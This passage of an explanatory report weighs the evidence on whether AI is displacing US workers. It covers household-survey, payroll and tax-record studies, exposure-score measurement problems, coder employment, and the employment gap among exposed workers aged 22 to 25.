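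This test measures young people poorly because it depends on the last job held. Eckhardt and Goldschlag note that the CPS assigns no occupation to an unemployed person who has never worked. The 778,000 new entrants in the October 2026 jobs report, 11% of the unemployed, are therefore missing from any average of AI exposure among the unemployed. Misclassification is the bigger problem among people in their mid-twenties, since nearly all of them have had some job. An accounting graduate who waited tables in college and now cannot find work as an accountant counts as an unemployed waiter, which lowers the average.

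Some young people who don't find work never show up as unemployed. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that employment of young people in AI-exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight into a job from outside the labor force. Layoffs played a smaller part. The Yale test on the unemployed would miss most of that decline.

The California Policy Lab (2026) tracks unemployment insurance claims in California by AI exposure and found no evidence of a statewide surge in AI-related layoffs through May 2026. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* reports that claims did increase among highly exposed workers who were highly educated or who worked in San Francisco or in the technology sector. The tracker's creators caution that other economic forces could explain those increases. Increases in a few groups without a statewide surge are consistent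 with the Yale finding of no mass displacement, which leaves room for smaller effects.

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary published in November 2026, is the most direct challenge to the result on the unemployed. It reports that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because workers there take longer to find new jobs. Longer searches should have raised the average exposure of the long-term unemployed, yet coverage of the Yale tracker in June 2026 still reported no marked difference in how long exposed workers stayed unemployed.

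Different methods may explain part of the conflict. Kaymak compares occupations, whereas the Yale average covers everyone who is unemployed for any reason. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, found that the chance of finding a job fell most among exposed workers with a strong attachment to the labor force, but that less exposed workers accounted for about half of the total decline since mid-2023. If both groups are having trouble finding work, the average exposure of the unemployed can stay nearly flat while exposed workers do somewhat worse. The Yale result is therefore better evidence against mass unemployment from AI than against a moderate disadvantage for exposed workers.

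### Whether a poor measure could hide an effect

The exposure scores behind these null results may be wrong. If many occupations are in the wrong group, the high-exposure group contains jobs that AI barely affects, the other groups contain jobs that it does affect, and the measured difference between them shrinks. If the errors are random and we measure both the score and true exposure in standard deviations, the estimated effect is the true effect multiplied by $r$, the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.64, the estimate would lose about a third of the effect, but a mass displacement would still be visible. With a correlation of 0.1, it would lose nine-tenths, and the tests would be nearly worthless.

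Nobody knows how closely exposure scores correlate with true exposure, but scores from different raters can be compared. Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico had several AI models rate the same tasks by the same rules. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. One model rated 3% of occupations as high risk, and another rated 51% that way. The Yale groups depend on how occupations rank rather than on the level of their scores, and the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other". Equitable Growth concludes that exposure scores "are not measurements; they are conjecture."

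The age of the scores is another weakness. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) objects that much of the debate still relies on scores from 2023, which describe particular AI systems at a particular time. The E2 rating is somewhat less affected, because the raters could count software that did not exist yet. But they could not have known how capable the models themselves would become, so an occupation in the low group may now belong in a higher one.

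The best response to doubts about one measure of AI exposure is to repeat the tests with others. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used five, including the human and GPT-4 ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, the Felten index, and a measure that Michael Webb built by matching the wording of AI patents to job descriptions. Trends in unemployment, exits from the labor force and changes of occupation were broadly similar across all five. On two measures, unemployment among the most exposed workers rose relative to everyone else between 2022–2023 and 2024–2025, by about 0.2 percentage points with the GPT-4 ratings and 0.3 with a measure that relied on GPT-3.5. Eckhardt and Goldschlag note that language models did the rating for only these two measures.

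The null result also held with measures built from patents or abilities, apart from those small differences, so one bad set of scores probably doesn't explain it. But all five measures estimate what AI could do, so the comparison can't resolve the objection that exposure is different from use.

Studies based on AI usage have so far had similar results for the whole workforce. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers with high observed exposure. The Yale team also grouped workers by whether people in their occupation mainly used Claude to automate or to augment work, and Urwin reports that the groups' shares hardly changed between 2022 and 2025.

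The size of those groups, however, depends a lot on how one treats tasks that never appear in the logs. If an occupation has 20 tasks and only two appear, both as automation, its automation share is 100% of observed tasks but 10% of all tasks. According to Datamation, about 70% of workers are in "automation-heavy" occupations counting only observed tasks, but a low single-digit percentage are if missing tasks count as zero. A stable trend is informative under either rule, but neither figure is a usable estimate of how many jobs AI is automating.

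Usage logs also reflect who the users are. Programming looks more exposed on a platform popular with programmers than on one popular with nurses. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) changed only the platform that supplied the data, and the estimated link between exposure and employment after ChatGPT's release changed by a factor of 1.9. The link changed sign when they switched between a single company's consumer and business data. Because errors like these are not random, they can create an apparent effect as easily as hide a real one, and the simple calculation of shrinkage no longer applies.

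According to TechInformed, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), published in August, combines three estimates of theoretical exposure with two sets of usage data, from Claude and Microsoft Copilot, and sorts occupations into four groups. Combining several measures should reduce the influence of any one platform or rater. The top group has 206 occupations, including customer service representatives and web developers. By 2035, the Bureau expects employment to fall by 5%, or 141,800 jobs, for customer service representatives and to grow by nearly 4% for web developers.

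As those two projections suggest, a high-exposure group contains both occupations that AI may shrink and occupations that it may help to expand. The Bureau's categories do not separate automation from augmentation, and better scores would not solve this problem. The group's total employment can stay level while some of its occupations lose many jobs. The stable shares in the Yale study rule out large net losses across exposed work as a whole, but are much weaker evidence about any single occupation.

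The claim that exposure scores are too poor to detect anything is also hard to reconcile with the Stanford result, which relies on the same scores. Scores that were mostly noise would be unlikely to reveal a 19% gap among young workers in millions of payroll records. But the gap could have a cause other than AI if the scores also reflect some other feature of the same jobs. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that highly exposed workers are better paid and more likely to have a degree than others, so anything that hurts new graduates in office work would also look like an effect of exposure.

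## Jobs and unemployment among exposed workers of all ages

The Yale tests track exposed workers over time, but they give only a rough idea of how those workers would have fared without AI. Other studies of the whole workforce estimate this by comparing exposed workers with less exposed ones. Most find that exposed workers as a whole have not done clearly worse since 2022, which is consistent with the Yale finding. But many of these studies use the same survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

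### Difference-in-differences

Suppose unemployment among exposed workers rises from 2.0% to 2.8% after a new technology arrives. The increase could come from the technology or from a slowing economy. Over the same period, unemployment among less exposed workers rises from 5.0% to 5.5%. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the second change from the first:

$$(2.8 - 2.0) - (5.5 - 5.0) = 0.3 \text{ percentage points}.$$

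The groups can start from different levels, because the calculation uses only the changes. But it assumes both rates would have risen by the same 0.5 points without the technology, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years.

In this example, a slowdown might instead raise both rates by the same proportion. The less exposed group's rate rose by a tenth, so the slowdown would add only 0.2 points to the more exposed group's 2.0% rate. The technology would then account for 0.6 points, twice the first estimate. The same problem arises with the real data, because the most exposed workers have lower unemployment than the least exposed.

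The method also assumes that AI does not affect the comparison group. Eckhardt and Goldschlag give an example in which this assumption fails. A firm has one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones, and AI takes over a third of the skilled worker's tasks. The firm then dismisses one of the less skilled workers and gives the skilled worker some of the less skilled workers' tasks. Because the dismissed worker was in the less exposed group, a difference-in-differences estimate would suggest that AI protects exposed workers.

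### Unemployment in the household survey

Eckhardt and Goldschlag divided occupations in the CPS into five groups by their score on the Felten index of AI exposure. Between 2022 and the beginning of 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. The difference-in-differences is −0.64 points, whereas one would expect a positive number if AI were putting exposed people out of work.

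Displaced workers don't always become unemployed, so Eckhardt and Goldschlag also checked whether exposed workers were leaving the labor force or changing occupations. The share of the most exposed workers who had left the labor force a year later was roughly flat after 2022, and lower than in any other group. These workers were changing occupations less often than before the pandemic, and were less likely than in 2018 to move into less exposed occupations.

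Eckhardt and Goldschlag looked at employment by industry to test for the kind of displacement in their three-worker example, since a firm that sheds less exposed staff still shrinks. Employment in the most exposed industries had grown steadily since the pandemic. They found the closest thing to an effect in publishing and data processing, two parts of the information industry where about 35% of businesses said they used AI. Publishing employment had fallen from its post-pandemic peak and leveled off, and data processing employment had been flat since 2023. They say this shows at most slower growth, and note that companies may simply have hired too many people after the pandemic.

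*What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), has since extended the unemployment comparison into 2026 with the same code. Unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth and 0.85 points for the least exposed. SIEPR concludes that the labor market is softening broadly and that AI is not driving the job losses.

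The newer figures are less reassuring than that conclusion. If both calculations start from the same point in 2022, the increase in unemployment for the most exposed workers more than doubled in about a year, from 0.30 to 0.77 percentage points, while the increase for the least exposed shrank slightly. The difference-in-differences went from −0.64 to −0.08, so exposed workers have lost nearly all their earlier advantage. They also started with lower unemployment, which makes a 0.77-point increase proportionally larger for them.

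Part of this shift may be seasonal, because the least exposed group includes construction helpers and the earlier figures end in winter, when construction work is scarce. But its direction matches Kaymak's finding for the Cleveland Fed that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations.

Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic made a similar comparison in March 2026, also using CPS data. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest scores on their observed exposure measure to the 30% with a score of zero, a group that includes cooks, motorcycle mechanics and bartenders. Unemployment among the exposed workers had risen slightly more since ChatGPT's release, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

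The parallel trends assumption is questionable for groups this different. The exposed workers earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the unexposed, who more often work in person. The two groups' unemployment rates have followed similar paths since then, which somewhat supports the comparison. But the next downturn could again raise unemployment more in one group for reasons unrelated to AI.

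Kolko's review for Brookings says exposed occupations may also differ in how much employers over-hired during the pandemic, whether the work can be done remotely, and how much it depends on immigrants or is hurt by tariffs. These differences can bias the estimate in either direction. If a tariff puts factory workers out of work, unemployment rises in the comparison group, which could hide an effect of AI. Layoffs at software firms that over-hired in 2021 could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

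In a Budget Lab follow-up, *What We Do and Don't Know About How AI Is Affecting the Labor Market* (2026), Martha Gimbel, Joshua Kendall and Ryan Nunn adjust for underlying differences between exposed and unexposed occupations. They still find no evidence of a relationship between exposure and changes in total employment, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). This makes it less likely that an obvious difference between office and manual work is hiding a large effect, although no such adjustment can account for differences that researchers have not measured.

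### What the null results rule out

A null result means a study could not distinguish the effect from zero, and how informative that is depends on how small an effect the study could have detected. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect a rise of about 1 percentage point in exposed workers' unemployment relative to the comparison group. Since the exposed group's rate is about 3%, a rise to 3.5% could easily go unnoticed.

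They also work through two larger scenarios. The first is a "Great Recession for white-collar workers". The US unemployment rate doubled from 5% to 10% in the 2007–2009 recession, and a similar doubling would raise the exposed group's rate from 3% to 6%, which their method should detect. In the second, employers lay off everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce. The unemployment rate would rise to 43% in the most exposed quarter and from 4% to 13% nationally, which would be obvious without a difference-in-differences analysis.

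These null results, like the Yale test on the unemployed, are much stronger evidence against mass unemployment than against a small effect, such as half a percentage point.

Comparisons of exposed and unexposed workers also reveal little about harm that AI does to both groups. Massenkoff and McCrory state that if unemployment rose in parallel for everyone, they would not attribute it to AI, because AI still cannot do many tasks. That is reasonable for direct replacement, since chatbots cannot do a waiter's job. But if office workers lost their jobs and spent less in restaurants, cooks and waiters would lose work too. The method would subtract those indirect losses from its estimate of AI's effect.

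### Evidence from payrolls and tax records

Bharat Chandar reached a similar conclusion from the CPS in *Tracking Employment Changes in AI-Exposed Jobs* (June 2025), before his work with ADP payroll data. In *AI and Labor Markets* (2025), he groups that paper with the Yale study and Eckhardt and Goldschlag's as showing at most small changes in hiring for exposed jobs. He says the CPS results had led him to expect minimal effects from AI. The payroll data changed his mind about young workers, but he still believes the overall impact is small.

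All of these studies use the CPS, as do SIEPR and Massenkoff and McCrory. If the survey reached too few unemployed office workers, all of the studies would understate unemployment among them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among studies using separate surveys, and checking it requires other data.

The studies' exposure measures overlap less than their data do. In *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve paper, Crane and Soto (2026) compared two measures, the Eloundou scores and Claude usage, by taking roughly the most exposed fifth of workers on each. Only about half of the workers in one group were also in the other. Studies that use different measures are therefore partly testing different people, so their results are stronger evidence when they agree.

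The ADP records are independent of the CPS and allow a more detailed comparison by age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, using firms present in the data since 2018. Growth in the most exposed occupations was 1.4 percentage points lower than in the least exposed at ages 31 to 34, 0.1 points higher at 35 to 40, 3.1 points higher at 41 to 49 and 0.9 points lower at 50 and over. None of these differences is statistically significant, but each has a margin of error of about 6 points, so they don't rule out a relative loss of a few percent in any one age group.

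The evidence is less clear for workers aged 26 to 30. Their employment grew by 4.8 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, which is within the margin of error. In a second sample of firms present since 2021, the shortfall was 7.4 points and statistically significant. It shrank to 1.4 points and was no longer significant when the researchers accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation.

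The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, across all ages, employment since ChatGPT's release grew 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed, a gap of about 3 percentage points over three and a half years. The gap is modest, but unlike the unemployment gap that Eckhardt and Goldschlag found, it is in the direction one would expect if AI were reducing employment.

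The growth figures are probably too high. The sample contains only firms present throughout the period, so it leaves out every company that closed, and employment in it has grown faster than in the country as a whole. This should affect the comparison between occupations less, unless firms with many exposed workers were more likely to close.

Surveys of employers don't rely on the CPS or the exposure scores. SIEPR reports that only 5% of firms in Census Bureau data say AI has affected their employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed headcount or improved productivity. Kolko warns against relying on companies' statements, because a chief executive would rather blame a hiring freeze on AI than admit to over-hiring. That bias should make firms exaggerate AI's effect, so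 the large majority that report none are fairly credible. But a manager may not notice a gradual slowdown in hiring, or may not connect it with AI.

### Employment gains in exposed industries

*AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) finds that AI has increased employment. It uses data from 2017 to 2024 from the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, a count of jobs based on tax records that covers nearly all US employers.

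Makridis and Johnston compared industries across states. In an article about the research, they give the example of the oil industry, which is exposed to AI to different degrees in Texas and Oklahoma because it employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers in each. If oil employment grows faster in the more exposed state, a rise in the oil price cannot explain the difference, because it affects both states. General growth in that state cannot explain it either, because the researchers also account for changes that affect a whole state. This method rules out many alternative explanations that national comparisons leave open.

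The researchers found that raising exposure by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, increased employment by 3.9% by 2024. Employment rose where AI needs a person to work with it, but they found no significant effect where AI can do tasks on its own. The gains were concentrated in states where workers change jobs often and were close to zero elsewhere. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefits depend on people moving into new roles.

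The timing makes it hard to accept AI as the whole explanation. The gains began in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Johnston and Makridis attribute them to early business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, and Jasper, which writes marketing copy. But they estimate that the same difference in exposure raised output by 7% to 10%, depending on the version of the research. Eckhardt and Goldschlag report that even in early 2024, only 5% of businesses told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services. Those few adopters would have needed very large gains to raise a whole industry's output that much.

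The exposed parts of each industry may have done well after the pandemic for another reason. For example, a Texas oil company with many office workers could keep them working from home, while a competitor with mostly field crews could not. The researchers' controls would not remove that difference, because it exists between companies in the same state and industry.

Even if AI caused the gains, it could still have displaced workers in particular occupations. The tax records count everyone in an industry, so a bank that replaces clerks with software and hires an even larger number of salespeople shows up as growth. Makridis and Johnston make this point when they discuss the losses among young programmers and customer service workers. Their study also doesn't track workers moving between industries, so exposed industries may have grown partly by drawing workers from others.

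### Coders

Crane and Soto studied "coders", because they thought an effect of AI should appear among them first. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for more than a third of conversations with Claude in early 2025, although they employed only 3.4% of workers, and nearly all of those conversations concerned programming. Crane and Soto defined coders mainly by O\*NET's rating of how important programming skill is in each occupation. The group covers about 3.7% of US employment, and software developers are the largest part of it.

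Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year from roughly 2015, when the data begin, until ChatGPT's release, and by about 1% a year after that. In industries where more than a tenth of workers are coders, growth fell from about 6% a year to roughly zero.

Some of the slowdown could have come from the industries that employ coders, since interest rates rose in 2022 and people spent less on online services as the pandemic ended. Crane and Soto estimated how coder employment would have changed if coders had kept pace with the other workers in their industries. Suppose half of all coders work in software firms, where other employment grows by 4%, and half in banks, where it grows by 2%. Coder employment would grow by 3% if it kept pace. If it grows by only 1%, the 2-point shortfall is specific to coders.

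On this measure, coders were falling behind their industries by about 1 point a year before ChatGPT and about 4 points a year afterwards, so roughly 3 points of the slowdown were new and specific to the occupation. As a check, Crane and Soto ran the same test on the fifth of workers least exposed to AI and found no significant change over the full period.

A shortfall of three percentage points a year over three years, from a base of about 5.7 million jobs, comes to roughly 500,000 coding jobs that would otherwise have existed. Crane and Soto explicitly decline to conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy. Many people who would have become coders probably found other work, some of it in management or other jobs that now involve more coding. The estimate also excludes any jobs AI created elsewhere by making firms more productive.

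The link to AI is plausible but unproven. A formal test dates a break in the trend to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, although the gap between coders and their industries widened significantly only in mid-2024. Crane and Soto suspect that the test conflates the end of the pandemic with a later effect of AI. A 2022 tax change also made developers more expensive to employ, because firms could no longer deduct research costs, including many software salaries, in the year they paid them. But the slowdown also appears in industries with relatively few coders, where the tax change should have mattered less.

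The result is also sensitive to who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group about 25% larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant.

Demand for coders has not collapsed. SIEPR cites data from the job site Indeed showing that postings for software developers grew faster than postings for other occupations in the year to July 2026. Developer postings had fallen by more than 50% in 2022 and 2023.

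The coders' slowdown would barely show up in the dissimilarity index, the Yale team's measure of occupational mix. Before ChatGPT, coders were a growing share of the workforce, which raised the index. Since then, their numbers have grown about as fast as private employment overall, so their share has hardly changed. If their numbers had kept growing at the old rate for three more years, they would have added close to half a point to the index. A slowdown in a fast-growing occupation therefore makes the index rise less, even if the cause is AI doing the work.

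## The 19% gap among workers aged 22 to 25

Crane and Soto's figures for coders combine recent graduates with people close to retirement. The ADP payroll records cover enough workers to analyze each age group separately. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports large declines in employment since ChatGPT's release among software developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines among those slightly older, and growth among the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar split across AI-exposed occupations in general, which they measured as the 19% gap.

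### How the study groups firms, jobs and ages

The researchers follow a fixed set of firms because ADP's list of clients keeps changing. If a bank moves its payroll to another provider, its tellers disappear from ADP's records even though none has lost a job. Official payrolls grew by 3.1% between November 2022 and June 2026. Over the same period, employment in ADP's data falls by 3.7% when firms that joined or left are included, and grows by 6.3% in the fixed set. Neither figure matches the official one, but headcount changes in the fixed set at least reflect how many people those firms employ.

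The researchers rank the occupations in ADP's records by GPT-4's version of the Eloundou exposure score and divide them into five groups. The least exposed group includes warehouse laborers, housekeepers and plumbers. The second group includes nursing assistants, cashiers and electricians, and the third includes registered nurses, truck drivers and schoolteachers. The fourth includes sales managers, lawyers and graphic designers. The most exposed group includes accountants, receptionists, customer service representatives and software developers.

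Each group contains about a fifth of the occupations, but the number of workers varies widely between groups. In the sample used for the Stanford lab's monthly updates, the most exposed group has 38.3% of all employment and the least exposed has 6.4%.

Some of the occupation codes look wrong. Chief executives are the largest occupation in the most exposed group, ahead of customer service representatives, who outnumber them many times over nationally. Such mistakes would make the gap look smaller, as would random errors in the exposure scores.

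How the researchers handle missing codes also affects the size of the result, though not its direction. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed group is down 12% when the researchers fill in missing codes and 8% when they exclude workers without codes. If employment in the less exposed groups grew by 10% either way, excluding those workers would narrow the gap from 20% to 16%.

The study groups workers into six age bands (22–25, 26–30, 31–34, 35–40, 41–49, and 50 and over), and people move between bands as they get older. Someone who was 24 when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 was 27 or 28 by June 2026 and counted in the 26–30 band. Only people who had recently turned 22 when it came out were still under 26 in June 2026, so the youngest band was by then made up almost entirely of different people. The study therefore compares how many people aged 22 to 25 these firms employed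 at different dates, rather than following one group of young people through their careers.

### Where the 19% comes from

The 19% combines the 11% fall in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups with the 10% growth in the other three. Had exposed employment kept pace, it would stand at 1.10 times its starting level. It actually stands at 0.89 times that level, so the relative employment gap is

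$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19.$$

Both inputs are rounded, so the exact gap could be anywhere from about 18% to 20%. Subtracting the two growth rates instead gives a difference of 21 percentage points. This is the same divergence as a share of employment in November 2022, whereas the 19% is a share of the level that exposed employment would have reached.

The researchers report that total employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell only 1.9% between November 2022 and June 2026, so the 19% figure does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Out of 1,000 workers in this age group in November 2022, about 570 would have been in the two most exposed groups of occupations, according to the study, and 430 in the others. By June 2026, there would be about 507 in the exposed occupations and 473 in the rest, for a total of 980.

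If exposed employment had grown by 10%, it would have reached 627. The shortfall is 627 minus 507, or 120 jobs. Only 63 of those jobs existed in 2022 and have since disappeared. The other 57 are jobs that the exposed occupations would have added if they had kept pace.

The comparison with less exposed occupations also counts each graduate who takes a less exposed job instead of an exposed one twice, as a loss in one group and as extra growth in the other. Suppose 30 of the 570 exposed jobs disappear, and 30 graduates who would have become junior accountants become nursing assistants instead. Exposed employment falls by about 5% and less exposed employment rises by about 7%, which produces a gap of about 11% although everyone has a job.

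There is no obvious sign that this has inflated the 19% gap. In the three less exposed groups, employment grew by between 5% and 16% in every age band, with no clear pattern by age, so the 10% growth among young workers is ordinary. The researchers also found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between exposure groups. But that check would miss graduates who chose a less exposed occupation for their first job, who are the people most likely to have changed course.

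The researchers say they prefer this measure because it "requires no modeling choices". They did have to choose where to separate exposed from less exposed occupations, but the data support their choice, because the decline begins abruptly between the third and fourth groups instead of increasing steadily with exposure. In the sample of firms present since 2018, employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds in the second and third groups was within 4 percentage points of growth in the least exposed group. Growth was 14.5 points lower than in the least exposed group in the fourth group, and 17.9 points lower in the most exposed group.

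The gap is spread across many occupations. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds rose in about 60% of the least exposed occupations but in only about 30% of the most exposed ones. In the most exposed group, employment of young workers fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South.

### From 13% to 16% to 19%

The paper's earlier headline figures, 13% and 16%, come from comparing young workers in different exposure groups within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that makes a whole firm grow or shrink.

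Suppose a software company, where most jobs are exposed, cuts every type of job by 20%, and a hospital, where few are, expands every type by 10%. In the combined data, exposed occupations shrink relative to others, even though neither employer treated its exposed workers differently. A comparison within each firm would find no gap. The statistical model that does this has the form

$$\log E[y_{f,q,t}] = \alpha_{f,q} + \beta_{f,t} + \gamma_{q,t},$$

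where $y_{f,q,t}$ is the number of young workers in firm $f$ and exposure group $q$ in month $t$. The term $\alpha_{f,q}$ allows for each firm's usual mix of jobs, and $\beta_{f,t}$ for the ups and downs of the whole firm. What remains, $\gamma_{q,t}$, is the change in each exposure group relative to the least exposed one.

The August 2026 version still contains estimates of this kind, but no longer as its headline result. They show a decline of about 7% in the most exposed group and 10% in the next, and are the closest equivalents of the earlier 13% and 16%.

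| Version of the paper | Data to | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Within firms | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | Within firms | 16% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Within firms, most exposed group | about 7% |
| August 2026 | July 2025 | Simple, across all firms | 15% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Simple, across all firms | 19% |

The drop from 16% to 7% probably does not mean that young workers recovered, because the simple gap widened over the same months. The researchers had improved how they match ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores and begun filling in missing codes. They acknowledge that these changes affected the within-firm estimates more than the simple comparison. The earlier rise from 13% to 16% came with only two more months of data, so revisions or statistical noise may also explain part of it.

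Only the 15% and 19% figures are directly comparable, and the increase between them is good evidence that the gap kept widening after the first paper appeared. The lower within-firm estimates suggest that a large part of the 19% reflects slower growth at firms that employ many exposed young people, rather than a shift away from exposed jobs inside each firm. The link to AI would be weaker if those firms were struggling for other reasons. But the within-firm estimates could also miss part of AI's effect, since a call center that shrinks because chatbots answer its calls would count as a firm-wide decline.

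### Older workers, hiring, automation and pay

Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, similar to growth in less exposed occupations. A fall in demand for accounting or customer service should affect experienced workers too, so a general decline in office work is unlikely to explain the gap. A problem that affects only people looking for their first professional job could still explain it.

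The researchers also divided the change in employment into hiring and separations. Their hiring rate is the number of workers who joined a firm during the year, divided by the number of workers in that age and exposure group a year earlier. The separation rate is calculated the same way for workers who left. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure. Among young workers, hiring rates diverged between highly exposed occupations and the least exposed ones. The separation rate fell at least as much in the highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, whereas a wave of layoffs would have raised it.

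A modest cut in hiring is enough to shrink such a narrow age band. Suppose a firm has 100 analysts aged 22 to 25. Each year 25 of them turn 26 and 15 leave, so the firm must hire 40 to keep the number constant. If it hires 36, the group shrinks by 4% a year even if no one is dismissed. The most exposed group has shrunk by an average of 3.8% a year since ChatGPT's release, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The 25 analysts who turned 26 still have their jobs, which is one reason a hiring slowdown takes longer to appear in older age bands.

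Employment losses are largest in occupations where people mainly use AI for automation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to score occupations on automation, augmentation and overall use, then estimated how each score related to employment growth with the other two held constant. Accountants and receptionists are among the occupations with the highest automation scores, while marketing managers and nursing assistants are among those with the lowest. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the automation score. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and less than 2 points in every older age group. With more recent Claude data, the difference is 8 points for the youngest workers and shrinks similarly with age.

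The evidence on augmentation is weaker. Higher augmentation scores were associated with employment growth about 2 points higher at ages 41 to 49 and slightly less at 50 and over, but had no statistically significant relationship with employment among young workers. The lab's monthly updates show no clear relationship for them either. The data support the claim that young people have lost ground where AI automates work, but don't show that they gain where it assists workers.

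Pay has changed much less than employment. Average base pay, adjusted for inflation, followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations at every age. This average could mislead, because a firm's average pay rises when it stops hiring lower-paid beginners, so the researchers looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs for those who stayed, but this was not specific to the young. Starting pay for young new hires had no obvious relationship with exposure.

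Base pay excludes bonuses, overtime, commissions and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations. If firms had cut these, the data would not show it. Employers are also often slow to adjust salaries, which the researchers mention as a possible reason for the small changes so far.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

The researchers propose that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks, courses and written procedures, than tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, mentors and seeing many real cases. A new accountant knows the tax rules, and a language model trained on those rules can reproduce them. A senior accountant also knows which clients leave things out and which irregularities warrant a phone call. If AI supplies codified knowledge cheaply, firms have less reason to hire people who offer little else, while experienced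 staff may become more productive.

*‘It’s not going away’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune interview with Brynjolfsson, gives a slightly different account, in which AI first takes over tasks that firms often give to beginners, such as retrieving, summarizing and formatting information. The two accounts are compatible, but the exposure scores cannot be used to test this one because each occupation has a single score, so a trainee lawyer and a partner count as equally exposed.

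Brynjolfsson and colleagues built two indices from O\*NET to test the knowledge-based explanation. The codified index starts with the formal education an occupation requires and adds content such as mathematics, law and data analysis. The tacit index starts with required work experience and on-the-job training and adds content such as mechanical knowledge, resolving conflicts and coaching. Employment grew more slowly among young workers in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, and faster among middle-aged and older workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge.

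Both results are in the predicted direction, but the one for young workers is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for the share of college graduates in each occupation. The codified index relies heavily on required education, so it may largely identify jobs for graduates, which could be doing badly for other reasons. The result for tacit knowledge and experienced workers holds up after the same adjustment.

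If this explanation is right, the disadvantage should also fade as workers gain experience. The 18-point difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations at ages 22 to 25 shrinks to about 5 points at ages 26 to 30 and almost nothing in the late thirties. The link with automation scores weakens with age in the same way.

Customer service is harder to explain this way. Much of the job takes weeks or months to learn, so a 50-year-old representative should have little advantage over a 25-year-old with the same training. Yet the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports noticeable declines in customer service employment in the two youngest age groups and growth in all the others. A hiring slowdown would produce much the same pattern even if older workers knew no more than younger ones, because people who already have jobs keep them and tend to be older. Among home health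 aides, who do physical work with little AI exposure, the youngest workers have had the largest employment gains. So the slowdown cannot be equally severe in all occupations, but that does not explain why it is worse in some.

In occupations where at most 30% of workers are college graduates, employment of young workers still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed ones, with a similar split up to age 30. This fits the explanation if codified knowledge includes the written procedures that bank tellers and office clerks follow. It fits less well with an index based mainly on schooling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience protects workers less in these occupations than in those with more graduates.

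The distinction between codified and tacit knowledge therefore predicts the direction of the age pattern and its gradual disappearance, but so does a hiring slowdown concentrated in office jobs. A better test would compare occupations with the same educational requirements and overall hiring rate but different amounts of codified knowledge. The researchers call their test suggestive and do not treat it as evidence of cause.

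### The Canaries Dashboard

Since June 2026, Stanford and ADP have published monthly updates of these trends on a website called the Canaries Dashboard. It covers about 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of those workers, so large changes in this age group barely affect total employment. The dashboard uses firms with five years of continuous records and moves that window forward each month, so its figures do not exactly match those in the paper.

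In July 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower than a year earlier, while their employment in the least exposed jobs was flat. *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly summary by ADP's chief economist, Richardson, counts this as the 34th month in a row of year-on-year decline, starting in October 2023.

The decline had been larger in June, at 4.3%, according to ADP Research, but one month of slower decline is too little to establish a new trend. The paper's gap widened from 15% to 19% in the eleven months to June, which means that exposed employment fell nearly 5% relative to less exposed employment. If the July rate of 3% persisted, the gap would continue to grow, but more slowly.

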